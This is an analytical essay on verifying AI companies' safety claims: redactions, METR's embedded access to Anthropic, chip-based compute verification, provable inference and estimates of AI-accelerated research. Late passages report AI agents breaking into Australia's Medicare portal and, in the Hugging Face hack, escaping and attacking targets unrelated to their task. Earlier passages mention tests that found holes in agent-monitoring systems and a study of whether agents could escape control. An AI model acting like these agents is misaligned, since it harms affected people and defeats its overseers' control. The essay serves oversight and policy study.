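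A summary with declared redactions can come out sooner. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two. Readers at least learn that something is missing, though they can't tell whether it would have changed their minds.

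A declaration that nothing was removed can also be less reassuring if the reviewers saw limited evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their METR colleagues saw far more for the November report but could publish a much smaller share of what mattered.

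Developers can disclose the most detail to vetted researchers, and Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Disclosure of this kind protects secrets only if the researchers keep them. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved can discuss an unreleased model, and they use codenames. Such rules make it harder for other scientists to question the researchers' conclusions, which removes much of the benefit Cotra hopes for.

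Evaluators have secrets to protect too, such as their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both sides. In principle, a secure computer could run an evaluator's hidden questions on a developer's hidden model and release only the score. That would suit a standard test better than an open-ended investigation, in which evaluators choose each question based on what they have just found.

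Vetted access and declared redactions work better together than separately. METR had both when it questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the early-warning threshold. It had read the private version of the August risk report, and it was free to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Someone reading only the public version would have had to rely on Anthropic's judgement. But Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from METR's review, and the published terms did not give an independent referee the power to overrule its redactions.

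## What can be checked from chips and data centres alone

Anthropic could redact METR's findings because most of the evidence belonged to Anthropic. Outsiders can also get evidence from computing hardware. An inspector can count the chips in a building and measure their power use without asking the company to explain its research. If such measurements were enough to enforce limits on AI development, Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge would matter much less.

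### Why chips are easier to track than ideas

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Only a few companies, such as TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC, make the most advanced chips, so an authority could start recording them at the factory. The other inputs to AI development are harder to track. Electricity has many other uses, and an algorithm fits on a pocket-sized drive. Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues therefore base their scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* on accounting for what chips do.

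*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors could visit each declared site, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This requires no new technology, only that governments let the inspectors in.

Future chips might report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could answer from another machine while the real chip was anywhere in the world.

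Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing from its location, but restricting its network connections can limit what it does. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, which takes far more bandwidth than sending text to users. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another and only a slow link to everything else. The group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the links without seeing the company's code. However, researchers keep finding ways to spread training across distant data centres, so a link that is slow enough today might not be later.

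### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues start from the ways a company or state could break a rule:

- It could lie about what a declared data centre did.
- It could report a forbidden activity honestly and hope that nobody noticed.
- It could run an unreported job in a declared data centre.
- It could use a data centre that it never declared.

A cheat would choose whichever of these methods inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of detecting each of the first three but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the system would have about a 30 percent chance of catching a careful cheat.

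The scheme has six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle deal with every kind of cheating, and several together would provide backup.

| Layer | What it observes | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips make of their own activity | Activity on chips with compromised security | Basic versions are common but probably hackable; some chips may need replacing |
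| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Forbidden work disguised as a declared job | Some versions would fit existing chips; the analysis is unsolved |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | Jobs small enough to fit within the margin of error | Would fit existing chips; needs new sensors and secure computers for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Projects with few, loyal staff | Could start soon |
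| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | People who lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked systems and human sources | Well-hidden projects | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The chip layer relies on secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting unless it runs approved system software. That software could log each job and sign the log. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let evaluators test a developer's model without seeing the model or revealing the tests. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. But both sides have to trust the hardware. Chinese and American inspectors might each suspect that the other country's chips contained a hidden way to falsify their logs.

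Sensors avoid some of that problem because they sit outside the chip. A company would declare the jobs it had run, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of them on a small, secure cluster that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the inspectors would estimate how much computation all the declared jobs needed and compare it with the sensors' power readings. A large gap would suggest that the chips had also done undeclared work. A company might respond by declaring pointless jobs that ran as declared but used far less computation than they appeared to need, so inspectors would need ways to spot code written to fool them.

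Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers solve problems like these. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the tools they examined needed years of development, though more physical access could often substitute for better technology. The forum user David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Immature technology therefore makes an agreement more expensive but does not rule one out.

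The RAND scheme does not specify whether a government body or a third party should do the checking. If the equipment releases only a pass or a fail, it could send the same result to several verifiers without exposing any more of the company's secrets. At least for this kind of evidence, that removes one of the main drawbacks of having several auditors. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. Some of the proposed devices could switch chips off as well as monitor them, and the scheme's designers suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

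### What a limit of 10^26 operations covers

The claim "This training run used fewer than 10^26 operations" is the kind that these layers suit best. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run would need:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew 1.4 kilowatts, the site would need about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes use. A company would struggle to hide a site like that from its own government.

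The difficulty is that developers keep learning to do more with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, a model of similar capability would need far less hardware each year:

| Time | Operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
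| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.3 MW |

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of high-end chips over several months. After two years of such progress, this project would be too small for the scheme to cover.

Some important models already fall below compute thresholds. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Outside analysts had made those estimates knowing roughly what chips could do and what Anthropic charged for its models, and the correction came from the company. An inspector with access to the data centres would have estimated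 the compute more accurately, but neither the inspector nor the analysts could have deduced from the chips alone how capable the models were.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could, on its own, miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

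At the same speed per chip, 10^25 operations would take about 3,200 chips 90 days. Sixfold annual progress would cancel out the tenfold cut in roughly 15 months, so a legislature that wrote the new number into law would soon have to change it again. McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, and a power meter can't measure either.

A lower threshold is also harder to verify. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log and publish how they use their chips. They accept that their basic method would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even against such attempts. For a company with 100,000 chips, 6 percent of a year's 36.5 million chip-days is about 2.2 million, enough for about 7.6 × 10^25 operations at the speed assumed above. An error of that size could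 hide seven training runs of 10^25 operations, but not one of 10^26.

Some researchers would limit pretraining loss instead, because loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But inspectors could not check a model's loss without access to the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say they think such a limit would help, though less than other pacing proposals. They warn that a company could get around the limit by building a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a "Z" appeared, so its loss would understate its ability. Kaplan adds that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

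Users disagreed about how much the falling compute requirement undermines international agreements. backslashN considered Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for such agreements. Plan A, for instance, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods were about three times as efficient. Matching that model would then still take 10^26 operations, or the 32,000 chips calculated above. A third user thought that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

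That last view seems right, and Baker and colleagues had said much the same in 2025. They doubted that any agreement could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely. Verifiers could instead monitor the most advanced projects, giving people time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Counting chips is still useful for this. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total stock of chips gives some indication of how fast it can progress, even when the size of one training run does not.

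### Finding hidden projects

Every hardware check depends on knowing where the hardware is. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examined 28 ways to verify an international ban on certain AI research and concluded that secret data centres were the hardest problem. A hidden project could use a secret data centre to test new ideas and to run AI models that came up with the ideas and wrote the code.

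Such a project could start very small. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 models each took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations, to develop. Eight chips at the speed assumed above would perform 10^21 operations in less than four days. Scher knew of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

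Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a hidden project would eventually want more chips. If inspectors reviewed the code for training runs in known data centres and looked for important methods that were new to them, the project would risk exposure by using its discoveries there. It could still use them in a secret data centre if it had one large enough, and each gain in efficiency would reduce the size it needed.

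Scher expected whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at finding covert projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers anonymity, money, and asylum for themselves and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

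The chance that someone will expose a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project with 500 staff would have a 99 percent chance of exposure, and one with 20 staff would have an 18 percent chance. A state could reduce these odds by choosing loyal people, threatening their relatives, or replacing staff with AI. Scher notes that most AI research now needs both experts and compute, but that compute alone will be enough once AI can do the research. Whistleblower programmes are among the easiest measures to set up now, but they could lose much of their value just as secret projects become more dangerous.

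Intelligence agencies could look for unusual chip rentals or AI researchers who had suddenly changed jobs, without relying on anyone to volunteer information. But a secret AI project would be harder to find than a secret weapons programme, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with much of a physical footprint. Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was in 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of reports about chemical and biological weapons that inspectors never found. An agency that accused another country of running a secret AI project might be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its sources, and other countries would have good reason to hesitate before accepting the accusation.

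A cheaper idea is multi-party attestation, in which five or more employees from different divisions of a company would regularly sign a statement that the company was not doing or planning any banned research. Scher compares this with the American law that makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Attestation might deter a mostly law-abiding company, whose employees would not want to go to prison for the company. Scher acknowledges that it would do little against a competent adversary. A government could order people to sign, or a company could choose signatories who knew nothing about the project.

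### How states could check each other

Two rival countries could verify an agreement without an international agency like the one Altman and his colleagues proposed. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each country stationed inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other. Arms control treaties before and after it also let each side watch the other with its own satellites and forbade interference.

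An AI agreement between the United States and China could work in a similar way. Each country would declare its large data centres, and the other would choose which ones to visit. Engineers from both countries would examine the sensors before anyone installed them. Computers that both sides guarded would rerun samples of the declared work and release only whether the results matched. Each government would then decide for itself whether the other had complied. If it concluded that the other had not, it could resume its own development or cut off chip exports.

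No neutral body would settle disagreements, so an ambiguous reading could end the agreement. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting country first ask for an explanation, then investigate narrowly, and only later demand that the other side temporarily shut down a cluster. The inspecting country would also have to work out whether a company had cheated alone or with its government's help. One clue would be who reported the violation, because a government should normally notice cheating on its own territory before foreign inspectors do.

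Countries that have the right to inspect one another may not use it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. Governments may be reluctant to accuse one another openly, or may fear being inspected next. An AI agreement might therefore work better with routine inspections, which imply no accusation.

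A Chinese or American company could escape mutual verification by renting chips in a third country that neither government could inspect. Scher and Thiergart note that keeping chips concentrated in a few places, for example through export controls, would reduce the number of governments that had to take part. Mutual verification also requires considerable central power within each country. The US government, for example, could not promise China access to a private company's data centre unless it had the legal authority to make the company admit inspectors.

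### What cryptographic proofs can show

Inspectors who have found every chip may still want to know which models the chips are running. At present, a company could give outside evaluators one model to test and serve its customers another. In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that can detect such a switch.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a particular model by publishing a file calculated from the model's weights. The file fixes which weights the provider is using without revealing them. The provider can then attach to each reply a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone with the file can check the proof, so several rival verifiers could do so without holding the model. An evaluator could test the committed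 model and later confirm that customers were getting the same one.

The main obstacle is the chip time needed to produce proofs. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the team's tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A checker needed about 17 seconds to verify the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

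Proving every reply, at 72 times the normal cost, would be too expensive for any company, but proving a random sample might be enough. A verifier could wait until the company had sent its replies and then choose which ones it must prove. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7 percent to the company's computing bill. Because the company could not know in advance which replies the verifier would choose, it would risk being caught whenever it substituted another model.

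Users also have to trust the software. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. Someone still has to compare them by hand, which people outside Anthropic can do because the code is public.

A valid proof shows which model answered a request, but not whether the model is safe, what data it was trained on or how many operations its training took. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of development, and they could confirm that a company was selling only the models it had declared. They would be much less useful for enforcing the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed, because a company could prove which model wrote every reply to a customer while its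 engineers used a much stronger model on other chips, where nobody required proofs.

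## Whether firms' inside knowledge reaches outside checkers

Anyone verifying a claim about how much AI has sped up a company's research needs the company's internal data, and probably its researchers to explain what the data mean. A power meter or a cryptographic proof can't show the speedup. If Hayek and Polanyi were right about how hard such knowledge is to pass on, an outsider might never get enough of it. METR's work at Anthropic is the best test of this so far, because its staff have had increasingly close contact with the people who build the models.

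### How METR's access grew

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared internal documents, including the unredacted report and a draft review of it by one of Anthropic's own teams. It also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions on which its argument depended, then followed up on points such as how the company checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

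METR's questions improved the report that Anthropic published. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist, but Anthropic redacted relatively little from its report, mainly technical details of how it trains models and filters training data. METR thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance.

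In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, to test some of its systems for monitoring AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Two months later, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". The survey covered only 16 people, so one answer was about 6 percent of the total. Someone who had seen only the published summary could hardly have found the mistake.

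Access did not grow steadily, however. In September METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mostly on information that Anthropic supplied. That was less than METR had received in the spring for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. The terms of publication varied too:

| Project | What METR could see | What the company controlled |
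|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Internal models and their written reasoning; other non-public evidence | Which non-public evidence METR could publish, but not the rest of the text |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview; the model itself for 10 business days | Anthropic could edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text |
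| Assessment of research speed, August to October 2026 | Internal research data, scores of unreleased models and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, but has no veto |

### The terms for embedded evaluators

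On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR the employee-like access that Amodei had promised a month earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

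METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic can redact certain categories of information and decides what falls into them. On paper, this right is narrower than the one Anthropic had for the assessment of research speed, which let it redact anything non-public. How much narrower depends on the categories. If one of them is commercially sensitive information about training, for example, Anthropic could probably make most of the same redactions under either set of terms.

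Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Those examiners work for a public authority that can demand a bank's records, whereas METR has only the access Anthropic chooses to give it. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to admit such evaluators. Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough for the role in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

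### Measuring the speed of research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic is the most detailed example of what an outsider can learn. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw data on both main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed researchers and could ask them what the numbers meant.

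METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of ability. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Including unreleased models changed this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9 and made a single jump much less plausible. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date on which most employees could first use it. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*,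 notes that this puts internal and public models on the same timeline. He adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

METR's overall judgement was that the pace had about doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, and it offered two possible explanations. Anthropic might have understated the abilities of its earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies might have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

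Working out how much of the acceleration came from AI was harder. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. An argument by METR's Thomas Kwa helps to explain why measuring how much code AI writes would not have settled the question. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI makes that part four times as fast. She finishes the same work in 62.5 percent of the time, so she is only 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, she would be at most twice as fast unless it also helped with the other half. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his model and its conclusion.

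METR's estimate of 2 is also easy to confuse with a figure in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe its work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been 1.2, so AI would have sped up the research by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because AI was already giving some help in the earlier period. Both statements could therefore be true, and a promise to keep the speed-up below 2 would mean little unless it specified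 the baseline.

### What METR could pass on

METR also read the private version of the August report, and the difference between the two versions shows why access matters. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it wrote privately that the speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

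A verifier who checked only whether the public sentence was true might have passed it, because Anthropic's best estimate was below 2. But METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Ajeya Cotra went further than her METR colleagues, and Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that, from her reading of their assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

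Anthropic allowed METR to publish these criticisms two weeks before the company sold shares to the public, so it evidently did not use its redaction right to suppress every unwelcome conclusion. But investors might not have minded a finding that the company was improving its models faster.

Publishing the evidence was a different matter. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid speeding up its rivals. METR did publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so the public knows roughly what it is missing:

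| What METR saw | What METR could tell the public |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of released and unreleased models | How fast the combined index had risen |
| Data on training compute | Faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration |
| Researchers' views in interviews | They saw "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make major contributions to training on its own |
| Evidence on what might slow research down | METR had found no bottleneck holding back progress, but could not give the details |
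| Key intermediate measures of research | METR had seen them |
| Estimates of progress in algorithms | METR had seen them |
| Forecasts for a future model | METR had seen them |

Readers have to trust that the withheld evidence supports the conclusions, even though much of it could be interpreted in several ways and METR's own staff did not fully agree. If one of them had argued for 1.3 and another for 3, an outside economist could not examine the evidence to judge whose argument was better. Readers also have to trust that Anthropic gave METR complete and accurate records.

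Some knowledge didn't reach METR either. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so outsiders can't infer from the decision what the check would have found. But one of the figures that a limit on capabilities research would depend on went unchecked, though it should be among the easier ones to extract from a company's records.

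The assessment is evidence against a strong version of the Hayekian argument. A few outsiders learned enough in 11 weeks to correct the impression the company's public report had given. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so what they saw apparently changed their minds. The interviews presumably conveyed some of what researchers knew but had not written down. Most of what METR couldn't pass on was numbers and forecasts that Anthropic chose not to publish, rather than tacit knowledge.

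How much of its evidence METR can publish seems to depend on the subject. In the spring, METR studied whether AI agents at four companies could escape control, and found that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Learning about gaps in a company's monitoring does not help a rival train a better model, but learning which research methods are working might. Evaluators may therefore gain the most from access when they check claims about the speed of research, while the public learns the least of what they found.

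Someone other than the public could still check METR's work. A second team with the same access could make its own estimate before seeing METR's. A public authority could also demand the unredacted evidence and keep it confidential, which would protect Anthropic from its rivals just as well as redaction does. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. With either approach, readers would rely less on METR but would have to rely on the second team or on Congress.

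### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Other companies have given METR access for narrower projects. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed on or before 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. METR also lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments, but not SpaceXAI. As of early November, METR had not published a study like the one of research speed at Anthropic for any of these companies.

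Outsiders therefore rely on Google DeepMind for what they know about its research speed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the company's October report, which found no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

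Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts need not contradict each other. If easy improvements were running out, a lab's progress might have slowed without AI, and AI's help could have kept it steady. AI would then be a major factor, and the steady index would not confirm a claim that AI had not sped up research. The lab's work might also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu might have used looser language than the report. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without the kind of data that METR saw at Anthropic.

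Each company also has its own index, and the result depends heavily on the baseline period, so the two companies' figures don't establish that AI is speeding up Anthropic and not Google DeepMind. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points on its index in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The pace in 2026 would be double that of 2024 but only 11 percent above that of 2025, so a company using 2025 as its baseline could reasonably report no significant speed-up.

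Their figures for code are also hard to compare. Anthropic reported the share of its code that Claude writes, while Google DeepMind counted the changes that still needed human help. Both figures could be true of the same company, because an engineer can guide a change that an AI model then writes.

At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare. She also said that the software around a model can matter as much as the model, and that good software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Two companies running the same benchmarks could therefore still get misleading results if one gave its model better tools.

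To compare their research speed, companies would need to agree on the benchmarks, the tools, the baseline period and whether to date a model from its internal use or its release. A different auditor could then apply the same method at each company and publish only the result, so the companies would not need to send all their data to one body. Someone would still have to check that the auditors applied the method in the same way. Without a common method, even a central agency with access to every company would be comparing figures that measured different things.

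### How soon outsiders learn

The usefulness of inside knowledge also depends on when it gets out. METR's review of the August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but METR published it in November, 113 days later. A public review that took as long would come out after Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait had ended. Embedded evaluators could raise an alarm sooner, but the public would benefit only if someone outside the company heard it and could act on it.

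The hacking of Hugging Face shows that an outside investigation can add to a firm's own disclosure within a few weeks. In July, OpenAI disclosed the incident, and METR described the access researchers would need to investigate such cases. By 26 August, METR had published its own brief investigation of how the agents reasoned and worked together.

That investigation quickly influenced the wider debate. In his September essay, Amodei linked to it and gave the incident as one of his two reasons for calling for a slowdown. He stressed that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and urged every frontier developer to act as if this one had happened to it. He would have known from OpenAI's first announcement that the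 agents had escaped, but the evidence of how they cooperated made the incident look like a problem for the whole industry.

Australia took much longer to learn of a breach in one of its own systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the agent had taken patients' records, those patients would have lost about three months in which to protect themselves.

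A legal duty to report serious incidents within 15 days, as in Anthropic's proposed framework, might have shortened that delay. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI had already been slow to understand some of its agents' unauthorised traffic. It would also have had to decide that a breach with minor effects was serious enough to report.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This is more than many companies would volunteer, but OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot tell from the list how many others it left out or failed to notice.

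An evaluator working inside OpenAI in June, with access to the agents' logs, might have found the Medicare breach before the company told anyone. Amodei lists reporting incidents among embedded evaluators' tasks. The evaluator would have needed permission to tell the Australian government, or a legal duty to do so that overrode the company's right to keep the information confidential.

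## Whether a checker can judge the evidence it receives

An evaluator inside OpenAI in June who had the agents' logs would still have had to notice the Medicare breach among everything else the agents were doing, and understand what it was. After key AI companies promised to admit outside evaluators, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make sure the results would be useful. Most of the bargaining so far has been about access, such as which systems evaluators can see and what companies can redact. But what evaluators see supports a claim only if they would probably have seen something different had the claim been false.

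Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks documents alone are almost useless because auditors mainly need access to people. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports his view that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. This is an exaggeration, since METR could hardly have caught the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey without the underlying data, though METR could also ask the company what its data meant.

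### The claims behind "safe to use internally"

A company that says a model is safe to use internally is making several claims at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight:

| Anthropic's claim | What a checker would have to judge |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Whether a model could be hiding abilities from its testers |
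| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | How often the known problems occur in real use, and how serious they are |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely | Whether Anthropic's tests and its experience with earlier models would have exposed it |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Whether the tests cover the contexts that matter |
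| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the problems in claims 2 and 4 | How well the monitoring and the locked test environments work |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | How well they work against a model that is always trying to evade them |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Whether Anthropic has overlooked a route to catastrophe |
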